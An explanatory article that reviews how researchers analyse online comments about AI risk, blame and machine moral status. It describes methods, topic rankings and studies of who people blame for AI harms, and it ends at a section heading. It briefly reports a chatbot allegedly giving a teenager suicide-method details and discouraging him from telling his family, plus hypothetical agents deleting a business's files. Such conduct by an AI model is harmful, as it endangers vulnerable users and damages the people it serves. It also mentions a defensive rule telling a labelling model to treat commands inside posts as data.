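# Public views of AI risk and the moral status of AI in online comments

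## What is comment analysis, and what can it measure?

Comment analysis means systematically collecting and labelling comments or posts that people wrote for their own purposes, not for a researcher. Researchers use it to learn how people talk about artificial intelligence (AI): which harms they fear, whom they blame, what they want done, and whether they think a machine can be wronged. The comments come from YouTube, Reddit, X (formerly Twitter) and Chinese platforms such as the microblogging site Weibo, and a single study may cover hundreds of thousands.

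Some older work used newspapers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from a corpus (the full set of texts that a study collects and analyses) of more than three million New York Times articles published from 1986 to 2016. Paid online workers rated each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and marked specific hopes and concerns. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, while the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI coverage. Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion because no other corpus reached so far back. But journalists wrote those paragraphs, and members of the public appear in them mostly when a reporter chose to quote them.

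Comment sections on news sites let readers give their views in their own words. In an early study, *‘I, for one, welcome our robot overlords’*, Boran took samples of 646, 1,108 and 922 comments on the Guardian's most-commented science stories about AI from September to November 2017, five years before ChatGPT launched. Boran wanted to compare the comments with the articles and see how commenters answered one another, to test whether a comment section can be a place for public deliberation. The conference abstract shows how researchers approached the problem, but it reports no results and so is not evidence of what Guardian readers thought.

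### How comments differ from answers

Survey researchers draw a sample from a defined population and ask everyone in it the same question. Researchers who analyse comments neither sample the commenters nor ask them anything. Murphy, Link and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Social Media in Public Opinion Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that social media users "post what they want, when they want, prompted or not". This makes silence hard to interpret. Someone who never comments on AI and jobs may be unworried, busy, or not on the platform, whereas a survey respondent can at least tick "don't know".

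One advantage of comments is that the people writing them usually have no idea that a researcher will read them, whereas people who know they are in a study sometimes give the answer that looks respectable. Commenters do know that other people will read them, and Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, note that people design posts for an audience, which survey answers mostly lack. The platform also affects what people post. A character limit makes opinions terse, and a like button with no dislike button may discourage people from posting views they expect to be unpopular.

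Comment counts measure what people thought worth posting, which can differ greatly from what they do. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main forum for users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Posts about applications such as programming became rarer over the three years, even as use of the product kept growing, probably because these uses had become routine or discussion had moved to specialist forums. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot rose steadily from May 2024, although OpenAI reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Both observations can be true, since a rare use may matter a great deal to the people who post about it.

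Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, combined 68 interviews at a high school and a survey of 934 people with a corpus of Weibo posts about generative AI, which produces text and images. One interviewee distrusted generative AI because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. Another worried little about accuracy in AI-written fiction but was far more sceptical of AI-written news. A post that says only "I don't trust it" could come from either person, whereas an interviewer can ask what someone meant. Lai and colleagues therefore treat the posts as a record of public discourse and use the survey to measure individual trust.

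Experimenters control what people see. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) randomly assigned 201 recruited participants to watch one of three short videos of people mistreating a robot. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' reactions probably come from the videos. The robots' appearance isn't necessarily the cause, because the abuse differed too. People tore the legs off one robot, but kicked and pushed the others. On YouTube, viewers choose the video themselves and may read other people's comments before writing their own.

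Some researchers use text analysis to choose what to ask in interviews. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) extracted topics from millions of newspaper articles and tweets about AI, then asked AI professionals about those topics in 57 interviews.

### The stages of a comment study

A researcher first decides what to measure and on which platform people might plausibly express it, then chooses search terms. Mistakes in the search terms are easy to make and sometimes impossible to correct later. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) catalogues the errors that can enter at each stage, and gives the example of searching for "Trump" to study opinion about the president. The search returns posts about Melania Trump and about playing a trump card, and it misses posts that refer to him only as "the president" or by a nickname.

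Precision and recall measure these failures, both in searches and in the automatic classifiers used later. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the search or classifier finds. At the search stage, low precision is less of a problem than low recall, because researchers can discard irrelevant posts afterwards but would have to collect the data again to recover missed ones.

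Collecting comments depends on the platform owner's willingness to allow access. Kostygina et al. (2023), in *Disclosure standards for social media and generative artificial intelligence research*, describe growing restrictions on data access at X and Reddit, and add that AI-generated posts can undermine confidence in what counts as valid social data. Lai and colleagues used 18 search terms to collect Weibo posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024, and had 595,403 left after removing duplicates and near-duplicates.

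The researchers wanted posts that discussed AI's consequences for society, so they excluded product announcements, tutorials, marketing, financial information, and entertainment content with no social angle. Two people applied this rule to 700 posts. The team settled the disagreements, labelled more posts to reach 2,200, and used these to train and test a classifier, a program that learns to reproduce human labels. The classifier marked 203,657 posts, about a third of the corpus, as possibly relevant.

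Researchers must choose how strictly to filter posts. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of AI companions and regulation in China, instructed a language model to keep any doubtful post, on the grounds that losing relevant material does more harm than temporarily admitting some noise. The model was also told to treat any command inside a post as data and not follow it, a precaution that human coders never needed. Dai and colleagues used a more mechanical filter, dropping posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which removes spam but also posts that other users ignored.

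The researcher must also choose which unit of text to label, such as a comment, a post with its title, or a whole thread. Fast and Horvitz chose paragraphs because a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it", while a worker labelling a full article might overlook the one relevant passage. A reply such as "exactly, and who pays for that?" makes no sense without the comment above it, so a study of dialogue, such as Boran's, has to keep threads together. The number of units can also differ from the number of people, since one person can post more than once. The 137,154 posts in the ChatGPT forum study came from 89,346 accounts. The Weibo team had no stable account identifiers, so it used nicknames to guess which posts shared an author.

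Researchers then sort the texts into categories, using a codebook or a topic model. A codebook is a written list of categories and rules for labelling each comment. Lai and colleagues developed theirs by reading sampled posts and revising the definitions, and ended with twelve topics plus a category for borderline material. A topic model is a statistical method that groups texts by shared vocabulary or meaning, without categories set in advance.

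Many older topic models treat a text as a bag of words and ignore how the words relate to one another. BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) groups texts by meaning instead. A language model turns each comment into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "The robot took my job" and "machines are replacing cashiers" should end up close together even though they share no words. With hundreds of coordinates, however, a comment's nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant from it, so the program compresses each list to a few numbers while trying to keep similar comments close together. It then looks for dense clusters of comments and leaves those that fit nowhere as outliers, with no topic.

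The last step finds the words that set each cluster apart. BERTopic joins all the comments in a cluster into one long document and gives every word a score:

score = (uses of the word in the cluster) × log(1 + A ÷ uses of the word in all clusters)

Here A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. If "job" occurs 200 times in a cluster and 250 times overall, it scores about 743 (with the natural logarithm). If "the" occurs 500 times in the same cluster but 10,000 times overall, it scores only about 347. The top-scoring words describe the cluster, and a person usually has to name the cluster.

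The user has more influence over the results than the word "statistical" suggests. They can set the number of topics by merging small ones, and Grootendorst describes the standard quality scores as proxies for "what is essentially a subjective evaluation". A single topic can also contain opposing opinions. For example, a cluster described by "job", "replace" and "workers" may include both people who dread automation and people who are eager for it.

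Human coders can apply a codebook to hundreds or a few thousand comments. For larger corpora, researchers now often use language models. Lai and colleagues used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assign topics and a stance to each of the 203,657 candidate posts, then compared its labels with human labels on a sample of 200.

These checks start with intercoder agreement, which is how often independent human coders give the same comment the same label, usually corrected for chance. The two Weibo coders reached 0.69 on relevance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance (the later discussion of sorting comments by responsibility and reasoning explains the calculation). So they had a fair number of disagreements even about whether a post was about AI's effects on society.

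Fast and Horvitz show how the number of votes required for a label affects its accuracy. Three workers labelled every paragraph, and the researchers compared how many of them had to mark a paragraph before it counted as mentioning military AI. Requiring one vote gave 81% precision and 100% recall. Requiring two raised precision to 100% but lowered recall to 59%, and requiring all three lowered recall to 18%. They chose one vote because many of the concerns were rare. The 100% recall may be an overstatement, since they searched for true cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had marked.

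The Weibo analysis of topics covers 152,485 posts, roughly a quarter of the original corpus, so its percentages describe those posts and not everything Weibo users wrote about AI. Events can also distort a trend. A burst of posts about deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images or recordings) at the end of August 2024 changed the mix of posts so much that Lai and colleagues reran their analysis without that month.

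### What researchers label in a comment

The labels need definitions because everyday words don't distinguish them clearly. In an invented example, a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, the cyclist's friends kick the robot, and people comment on a video of the incident.

Sentiment is whether a text's tone is positive, neutral or negative. "Love these little robots!" is positive. Emotion is the feeling a commenter conveys, such as fear or anger. "I'm scared to cycle to work now" conveys fear. An angry comment and a frightened one can both have negative sentiment. Stance is whether a text is for or against a named target, whatever its tone. "Wonderful news, the council is finally banning them" has a positive tone, but its stance is against the robots.

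The tone of online comments can be a very poor measure of opinion. Pasek and colleagues subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive words in 120 million tweets that mentioned Barack Obama, and compared the result with daily polls on his performance as president. The long-run trends were similar, with a correlation of 0.67 after smoothing, but the correlation fell to 0.44 for daily figures. One of the sharpest drops in tone came when hackers falsely reported that explosions had injured Obama, which had nothing to do with his performance. Pasek and colleagues concluded that sentiment was not a proxy for approval.

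Responsibility attribution is a commenter's view of who caused a harm, who is to blame, or who must put it right. A commenter can assign these to different parties, as in "The cyclist swerved, but the company should still pay the hospital bill." Reasoning style is the kind of reason a commenter gives for a judgement, such as consequences, duties and rights, or character. "They hit fewer people than vans do, so keep them" rests on consequences. Someone who objects that nobody agreed to share the pavement with a test machine appeals to rights, and might object even if the robots were perfectly safe.

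Other labels concern the robot itself. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for what it does, and a commenter who writes "that robot should be punished for what it did" treats the robot as one. Moral status means mattering morally for one's own sake. A being that has it is called a moral patient and can be wronged. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, give the example of a dog, whose treatment matters because it affects other people but also, very plausibly, because it affects the dog. Similarly, "Stop kicking it, it didn't deserve that" credits the robot with moral status, while "Stop kicking it, there are children watching" expresses concern only for the children.

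Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with experience (feeling) and agency (planning and acting). The comment "It worked out a shortcut, but it can't feel a thing" is high on agency and low on experience. People can credit a robot with agency without considering it a moral agent. For example, a commenter can think that the robot planned its route and still blame the company for where it went. A single comment may need several labels. In "shame on the company, that poor thing was only following its programming", the tone is negative, and the commenter blames the company and expresses pity for the robot. A coder has to decide from that one line whether the commenter believes the robot can suffer or is only being rude about the company.

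## Which harms from AI do people discuss online?

In most of the collections of comments and posts that researchers have analysed, people write a lot about work, cheating, fake content and distrust of AI companies, and little about extinction. This seems to fit the common claim that people worry more about losing their jobs to AI, or being deceived by it, than about AI wiping out humanity. But how often people mention a topic doesn't measure how much they worry about it, and the order of the topics can change when researchers search for different words, look on a different platform or use different categories.

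### Reddit in the first months of ChatGPT

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 Reddit forums for *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*. The comments date from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 to June 8, 2023. The search terms included "AI", but most were names of products, companies and techniques, such as "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" and "diffusion model", and none named a harm.

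BERTopic sorted the comments into 232 topics, and the ten largest held only 29% of the comments. The largest, with 1,488 comments, was about whether AI is intelligent or conscious. Gaming and strategy came next (1,424), followed by models and prompts (1,150) and the AI industry (1,112). Art was eighth (745), artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) was ninth (701), and job automation was tenth (581, or 1.7% of the corpus). None of the ten was about extinction, though some comments in the artificial general intelligence topic or the 222 smaller topics may discuss it.

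Qi and colleagues then had an OpenAI model label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Five of the ten topics leaned negative: consciousness and intelligence, the AI industry, the training of language models, art, and job automation. A topic leaned negative if it made up a larger share of all negative comments than of all positive ones. Such a topic was more negative than the corpus as a whole but could still contain many positive comments.

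A negative comment about AI doesn't always describe a harm. Qi and colleagues illustrate mistrust of AI by quoting someone who is unimpressed rather than frightened, and who thinks that GPT-4 only rearranges words and that "A.I." is a marketing buzzword. Job automation was a topic that leaned negative, but their sample comment on it argues that people will always invent new jobs. Their sample comment on AI's potential impact on society, a topic that leaned positive, predicts "the end of reliably documented events".

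Technical forums such as r/technology concentrated on technical progress, while r/Futurology and the stock traders' forum r/wallstreetbets were more interested in social consequences. Qi and colleagues classed the ten subreddits with the most comments as technical (seven) or non-technical (three) and compared their emotional language using LIWC, a program that measures how often a text uses words from psychological categories. Comments in the technical forums scored higher on both positive and negative emotion, and the researchers concluded that technical communities were more polarized. In the University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI*, Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed this to commenters' personal knowledge of the issues.

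It is doubtful that the scores show polarization, because they are averages. A forum where everyone is both excited and nervous would score the same as one split between enthusiasts and pessimists. The three non-technical forums also don't represent the general public well. They were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, the last of which grew up around a blog with a strong interest in AI risk.

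A fifth of the comments (6,797) came from one forum, r/singularity, where people discuss the idea that technology will soon transform the world beyond recognition. The forum's large share may help explain why machine consciousness ranked first and jobs only tenth.

### Weibo from 2023 to 2024

Lai and colleagues' Weibo corpus is much larger, with 152,485 posts on AI's social impact left after filtering, though the classifier used to filter them kept some irrelevant posts and removed some relevant ones. Nearly a third of the posts were assigned to multiple topics in the twelve-topic codebook, so the shares in the left half of this table overlap.

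| Largest topics | Share of posts | Topics about risks | Negative share within topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, productivity and industrial use | 37.3% | Misinformation and deepfakes | 83.0% |
| Social imaginaries and human–AI futures | 15.1% | Fairness and ethical responsibility | 67.6% |
| Content creation and originality | 14.4% | Privacy and data security | 63.8% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 13.4% | Long-term and existential risk | 62.2% |
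| Governance and regulation | 11.9% | Credibility and transparency | 57.3% |
| Education and AI literacy | 11.3% | | |

Only misinformation appears in both halves. Work was by far the largest topic, but its 37.3% share doesn't measure fear for jobs, because the topic covers productivity and industrial uses of AI and its posts were mostly neutral or informational.

Multiplying each topic's share of posts by the percentage of those posts that were negative gives a better idea of how much people complained about it. Negative posts about misinformation and deepfakes made up about 11% of the corpus (83.0% of 13.4%). Long-term and existential risk wasn't among the six largest topics, so its share was below 11.3%, and its negative posts made up at most about 7%. On Weibo, therefore, complaints about misinformation and deepfakes outnumbered complaints about long-term and existential risk. Jobs are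 harder to place. Negative posts about work would match those about misinformation if 30% of the posts about work were negative, but would fall far short if only 10% were.

The 83.0% figure for misinformation is not very surprising, because hardly anyone writes in favour of it. A category defined by a harm will mostly contain complaints, unlike one defined by an activity such as education, which will contain all sorts of posts. More surprisingly, over a third of the posts on long-term and existential risk were not negative. A neutral post might report someone else's warning, and a positive one might dismiss it.

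The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. Lai and colleagues separated long-term risk from "social imaginaries and human–AI futures", which had the largest positive share of any topic (33.8%). A post about whether machines will eventually run the world could plausibly fit either category. A single category for all posts about the distant future would have ranked second, ahead of misinformation.

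People who wrote about misinformation often raised other problems in the same post. Misinformation and fairness occurred together 3.4 times as often as they would if the labels were unrelated, and misinformation and privacy 3.3 times as often. A deepfake of a private person, for example, involves misinformation, unfairness and a loss of privacy, so assigning a post about it to only one category would leave out two of those concerns.

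The mix of subjects changed over the 20 months, but attitudes changed little. After adjusting for which search terms had found the posts, Lai and colleagues estimated that the share of posts about work and productivity fell by 8.3 percentage points, while education rose by 6.6 and emotional interaction with AI by 4.0. Misinformation also seemed to rise, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for posts on neighbouring days being related. With the mix of subjects and search terms held fixed, the share of negative posts rose by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 2.5). A platform can therefore look more hostile to AI because posts on an unpopular subject have increased, even when people's views on each subject have stayed the same.

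### Jobs, from hospitals to classrooms

Healthcare may be the clearest case of people worrying about AI's effect on work. In *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,020 Reddit posts and 36,555 comments from March 2020 to March 2025. They used BERTopic to identify topics, then merged these by hand into 14. "AI and human labor" accounted for 55.1% of the corpus, and the next largest topic, "personal sentiment", for 7.9%. They concluded that Reddit users care most about how AI will change human roles in medicine.

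The topic's keywords don't support such a specific reading. They are "AI", "work", "human", "time", "up", "data", "which", "most", "only" and "medical". Only "work" and perhaps "human" suggest labour, and words as common as "which" and "only" are typical of a leftover cluster of general conversation. Some smaller topics fit their names even less well. The keywords for "robotic and assistive surgery" include "gravity", "thrust" and "propulsion". Those for "AI in medical billing" include "debit" and "tap", and those for "AI in medical infrastructure" include "oil", "nuclear" and "solar".

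Tang and colleagues drew on 35 subreddits, including general ones such as r/worldnews and r/conspiracy, where discussion can easily move away from medicine. Two researchers checked 20 comments per topic and judged over 90% highly relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the topics' keywords. The 55.1% figure is poor evidence that AI replacing doctors is Reddit users' main concern about medical AI.

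Tang and colleagues found that 41.4% of entries were positive and 35.1% negative, and that the negative share grew from early 2023. "Job" was the most distinctive word in negative comments, while "work" was more typical of neutral ones. One commenter, whom the researchers paraphrase to protect the writer's privacy, predicted that hospitals will hire fewer radiologists if AI can do 90% of a radiologist's work. "Company", "money" and "pay" also marked negative comments, which the researchers interpret as a fear that firms will put profit before patients.

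A different set of categories can make the same concern look minor. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how several channels of public discourse present language models for health, and sorts the risks they mention into four kinds, of which risks to human-centred care were the least common. Tang and colleagues have a theme with almost the same name, "AI and human-centered healthcare", which covers 71.5% of their corpus. But their theme combines five topics, including the one about oil and solar power, whereas *AI as We Describe It* counts only mentions of a risk.

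Forums for particular professions make it easier to study how people think AI will affect their own jobs. *AI as a threat?* (2025) covers 72 of these forums on Reddit, for professions from actuaries to firefighters, with posts from 2009 to 2024. Professionals who often use mathematics and problem-solving at work expressed less concern about AI displacing them. Forums for professions that rely on teaching or selling had more discussion of how to use AI. The release of ChatGPT also affected how people saw AI, according to a synthetic control analysis, which combines comparison groups to estimate what would have happened without the release. Mathematical professions also differ from others in pay and qualifications, so their skills may not fully explain their lower concern. The posts stop in 2024, and people in those professions may feel differently about newer systems.

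Many workers describe adapting to AI as well as losing work to it. *ECHO*, a Princeton University project, used language models to find anecdotes about AI in 20 subreddits for creative workers, professionals and educators. The material includes over 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from December 2022 to July 2024, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Some people had lost jobs, but others had learned to use AI tools or moved to new roles. Studies that collect only stories of displacement will miss these adaptations. For example, *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026) uses 1,454 Reddit narratives about AI-driven job displacement, which can show how people experience the fear of losing work to AI but not how common that fear is.

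In education subreddits, people post more often about AI's threat to their own careers than about its threat to whole professions. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, analysed 253,222 AI-related posts and comments from 26 of these subreddits, covering November 2022 to April 2026. Cheating, its detection and its punishment made up 37.1% of the corpus, teaching 28.0%, and anxiety about careers and the future 15.7%. The posts about careers and the future were mostly personal questions, such as which degrees are safe from AI. Posts about AI replacing whole professions made up 0.9%.

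Posts about society-wide job displacement also drew few replies, although their tone was clearly negative. They averaged 8.0 comments each, against 35.5 for posts about enforcing the rules on misconduct. Yüce and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to answer an accusation of cheating than a diffuse fear about society. The exact shares of posts on each topic are uncertain, since two people who checked the topic labels agreed on only 43% of the sample, rising to 62% for the five broad groups. Even so, personal career anxiety had a much larger share (10.2%) than society-wide displacement (0.9%). Whether education forums worry about "AI taking jobs" therefore depends heavily on which of these two concerns is meant.

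### Fear and jokes about AI crime

*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026) analyzes 173 of the 229 comments under one YouTube video, "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?". It excludes the other 56, which contained only emojis, video requests or feedback on the channel. The study codes the comments using the theory of moral panic, which holds that people come to see something as a threat, blame a culprit (the "folk devil"), grow anxious, look for solutions, and eventually calm down.

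Thirty of the 173 comments (17%) presented AI as a threat, although the abstract gives the figure as 29%. Twelve comments expressed anxiety about the future, another twelve described a dystopia, and 45 named a culprit. The largest category, with 50 comments, was "subsidence", or playing down the panic. Of these, 28 made jokes and only 3 argued that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

Counting a joke as a sign of calm is debatable. Someone who writes that they always thank their chatbot so that it will spare them later may be laughing at people who fear AI, or admitting to the fear in a way that won't attract ridicule. The coding shows that fear of AI crime and mockery of that fear can appear under the same video. Because all the commenters were responding to a video about crime, it can't be used to compare crime with other harms.

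### Where people do discuss extinction

Extinction comes up far more in places that attract people interested in it. Writers on the forum LessWrong have debated catastrophic risks from AI for over a decade. Researchers examined 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release that were tagged for AI risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values).

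The researchers first read a small sample closely and found two kinds of risk discussed: abstract risk, in which future AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goals, and tangible risk, in which people misuse existing systems, for example to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and a program measured which set each post resembled more. The share of posts closer to tangible risk rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards, and there was a smaller rise after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Many posts mixed the two kinds. Most users had written some posts closer to abstract risk and some closer to tangible risk, though hardly any had written clear examples of both.

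Some of this shift may be a change in vocabulary. At least one example sentence for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, so a 2023 post that used ChatGPT to make an old argument could resemble the tangible examples more closely than the same argument made before ChatGPT existed. The shift remained when the researchers used stricter measures that gave less weight to ambiguous posts, but those measures relied on the same example sentences. Even after ChatGPT's release, about 60% of posts leaned towards abstract risk. Job losses had no category of their own, so the analysis can't show where they would have ranked.

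Invited experts also talk about extinction more than jobs, at least on one podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, 120 about employment, and 98 about human relationships. This reverses the usual ranking, although the host chose the guests and asked the questions.

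Counting how often people mention a harm is a poor way to measure how much they worry about it. In the same data, 106 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and 16 were neutral. One of the optimists is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that countermeasures can manage them. In a simple count of topics, his argument would add to the apparent concern about extinction. Optimistic conclusions about employment outnumbered pessimistic ones by 66 to 36.

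Optimists and pessimists disagreed much more directly about existential risk than about employment. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82.0% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 36.9% of those on employment. A person can consistently believe that AI will make society richer and that it will put some people out of work, but it is much harder to believe both that humanity can manage the existential risk and that control is impossible.

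### Do people worry about jobs and deception more than extinction?

*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, an analysis that its author shared with the effective altruism community, comes closest to a direct test. To find out whether Reddit users think about AI risk in the same terms as alignment researchers, the author used 40 search terms to gather posts from January 29 to March 1, 2026. Removing off-topic communities left 6,374 posts, which formed 23 interpretable clusters, the largest with about 10% of the posts. The clusters with the most negative tone did not include abstract existential risk; they concerned job replacement, spam made with AI, broken trust in particular AI companies, misuse of AI in schools, and the displacement of creative workers.

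This supports the claim to some extent, because the search terms included "AI safety" and "AI alignment", which should favour posts about losing control of AI. But they also included "AI replace jobs", which is likely to find people who are already unhappy about losing jobs to AI. Tone is also an unreliable measure of worry. Someone can argue in measured, technical language that AI will probably kill everyone, while someone else may be furious about a much smaller harm, such as AI spam filling their favourite forum.

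Search terms affected the Weibo ranking too. Lai and colleagues searched for deepfakes, among other terms, so their corpus was bound to contain posts about deception, including the burst in August 2024. Qi and colleagues used no search term for any harm, and neither misinformation nor deepfakes was a separate topic in their top ten. Searching for a particular harm will turn up more posts about it, but the two studies also differ in platform, period and method, so the search terms can't explain the whole difference.

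The platform studied can determine whether a subject appears at all. Anthis and colleagues extracted topics from newspapers and tweets. Their existential risk topic, with nearby words such as "singularity" and "wipe_out", came from Twitter, while their topics on job replacement, misinformation and bias came from the news. The newspapers also yielded a topic on campaigns about extreme risks, but its words included "autonomous_weapons" and "campaign_to_stop", which suggest a debate about killer robots more than one about superintelligence.

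Forums on a single platform can differ just as much. In the education corpus, career anxiety was the leading theme in r/nursing (32%) and r/medicalschool (31%). In r/Professors, the leading theme was the enforcement of misconduct rules (22%), and career anxiety wasn't in the top three. Yüce and colleagues took a quarter of their records from r/Professors and about 3% from r/nursing. With more nurses and fewer professors, the same method would have ranked career anxiety higher and cheating lower.

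The wording of the claim also favours jobs and deception, because each covers many situations. Fear for jobs can appear under careers, art, healthcare or automation, and deception can mean deepfakes, fake news, spam or a student handing in an essay that a chatbot wrote. Extinction usually gets one category, or none. If researchers add up everything that could count as jobs or deception and compare it with a single category for extinction, their choice of categories biases the comparison towards jobs and deception.

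The claim is best supported as a description of what people post on general platforms. Complaints about deception outnumbered complaints about extinction on Weibo, and the angriest Reddit discussions in early 2026 were about disruption people were already experiencing. The claim that people complain more about jobs than extinction is less well supported, because the largest corpora either mix job losses with productivity or don't count extinction separately. None of these studies can show which harm people fear most, because posting may also depend on having an urgent reason to post and a question that strangers can answer. A student whose professor has just accused them of cheating has both, so they may be more likely to post than someone who lies awake worrying about human extinction.

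## Whom do people blame for AI harms, and what do they want done?

People who post about a harm from AI often say who is to blame. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, deletes a business's files, and someone comments, "The company behind this needs to sort it out." The commenter may mean that the company caused the loss, that it behaved badly, that it should pay, or that it should stop the agent from doing it again.

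Commenters can give different answers about who caused a harm, who is morally to blame, who should pay and who should prevent future harms. When an AI agent deletes files, the agent caused the loss, but a commenter may morally blame a manager who ignored advice to make backups, expect the agent's maker to pay because it can afford to, and want the government to set rules for future agents. A codebook with a single category called "blames the company" would miss most of these distinctions.

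People may blame the developer that built the model or the deployer that offered it to the public. These can be different firms, as when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. People may also blame the user for the instructions they gave the AI, the victim for being careless, or the government for failing to set rules. Some blame the AI itself. Others blame nobody, either because they see the harm as an accident or because they think software can't be at fault. Coders can easily miss this last group because a comment that blames nobody contains no name to label.

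### Comments on crashes and deaths

Sun, Chen and Zhang (2025) used text mining on social media comments to find out whom people blame when automated vehicles crash. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that those commenters blamed the driving system, the human driver and the publicity for the vehicles.

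Comments can identify targets of blame that a researcher writing a questionnaire might not have thought of, such as publicity. In their survey about self-driving ambulances, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi let people blame the driving system or its manufacturer, the fire department, the crew, or "other". Anyone who thought advertising had encouraged too much trust in the vehicle would have had to choose "other". However, a list of the targets named in comments doesn't show how commenters divided the blame.

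*Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) analysed what the robotaxi company Cruise posted on X after a serious crash and how people responded. Commenters raised concerns about innovation, trust, accountability, transparency and security. They tended to respond positively, expressing emotions such as trust, when Cruise's messages suited the stage of the crisis and how much responsibility people attributed to the company.

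This evidence doesn't clearly show whom people blame, because a comment about accountability may demand that Cruise accept responsibility or complain that regulators let the cars onto the road. Someone who replies kindly to an apology may still think the company did something wrong. The timing also doesn't show that better messages improved the public's mood, since people may have calmed down as time passed after the crash.

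Deaths linked to chatbots are well documented, but studies of how commenters divide the blame for them are hard to find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes the death of a 16-year-old. ChatGPT had allegedly given him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive. Carro and Lagnado (2026) discuss this death and a similar one in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, and note that one could also consider parental oversight and the authorities' role in protecting minors. Comment analysis could measure how often commenters do so.

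So far, comments have provided much less evidence about whom people blame than about their mood. One reason is that a program can classify "disgusting" as negative, but neither a program nor a person can identify from that word alone whom the commenter is disgusted with.

News coverage is easier to analyse for blame, since journalists usually say who did what. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) looks at who faced calls for accountability in reports of AI incidents. After a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked police car in California, journalists held the company responsible rather than the driver. They noted that this was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle, and asked why Tesla could offer a system that it admitted was unfinished. By contrast, the study found only one response to a group of incidents in which governments had harmed the public,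 for example through wrongful arrests. This may only reflect which stories reporters pursued, so it doesn't show that the public excuses governments.

### Blaming the nearest human

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

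Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances so automated that the crew needn't touch the steering wheel or pedals. Even so, 21 held the crew most responsible for a crash in ordinary driving, while eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer and five chose the fire department. The answers hardly changed for emergency driving, although the staff trusted the ambulance less then. Those who chose the crew in both situations gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

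However, these were firefighters judging their own profession, and they may regard whatever happens in their vehicle as their duty. The survey also asked about "operational responsibility" without defining it, so some may have taken it to mean being in charge. One respondent said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take the driver's limited control into account when assigning blame. Participants recognised that drivers find it difficult to take over suddenly from an automated system, but still blamed the driver most. In 238 written explanations, people who pointed out the manufacturer's shortcomings gave the manufacturer more responsibility and the driver less. Those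 who said that a car is a machine and can't be blamed tended to give less responsibility to both the driver and the manufacturer.

By contrast, the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* summarises a study of semi-autonomous cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. Results for similar cars differ so much that there is no general answer to whether people blame the driver or the technology. The results probably depend a lot on what researchers tell participants about the crash.

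People also blame chatbot users. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards someone, and in every scenario some also criticised that person. One found it strange to keep arguing with an AI when "you can always just walk away". Another would have switched to a different model. Some thought the AI had behaved badly but found the exchange funny because the human had been so foolish. Others blamed the programmer, as the source of anything the AI might do.

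### Cause and blame when an AI agent robs a bank

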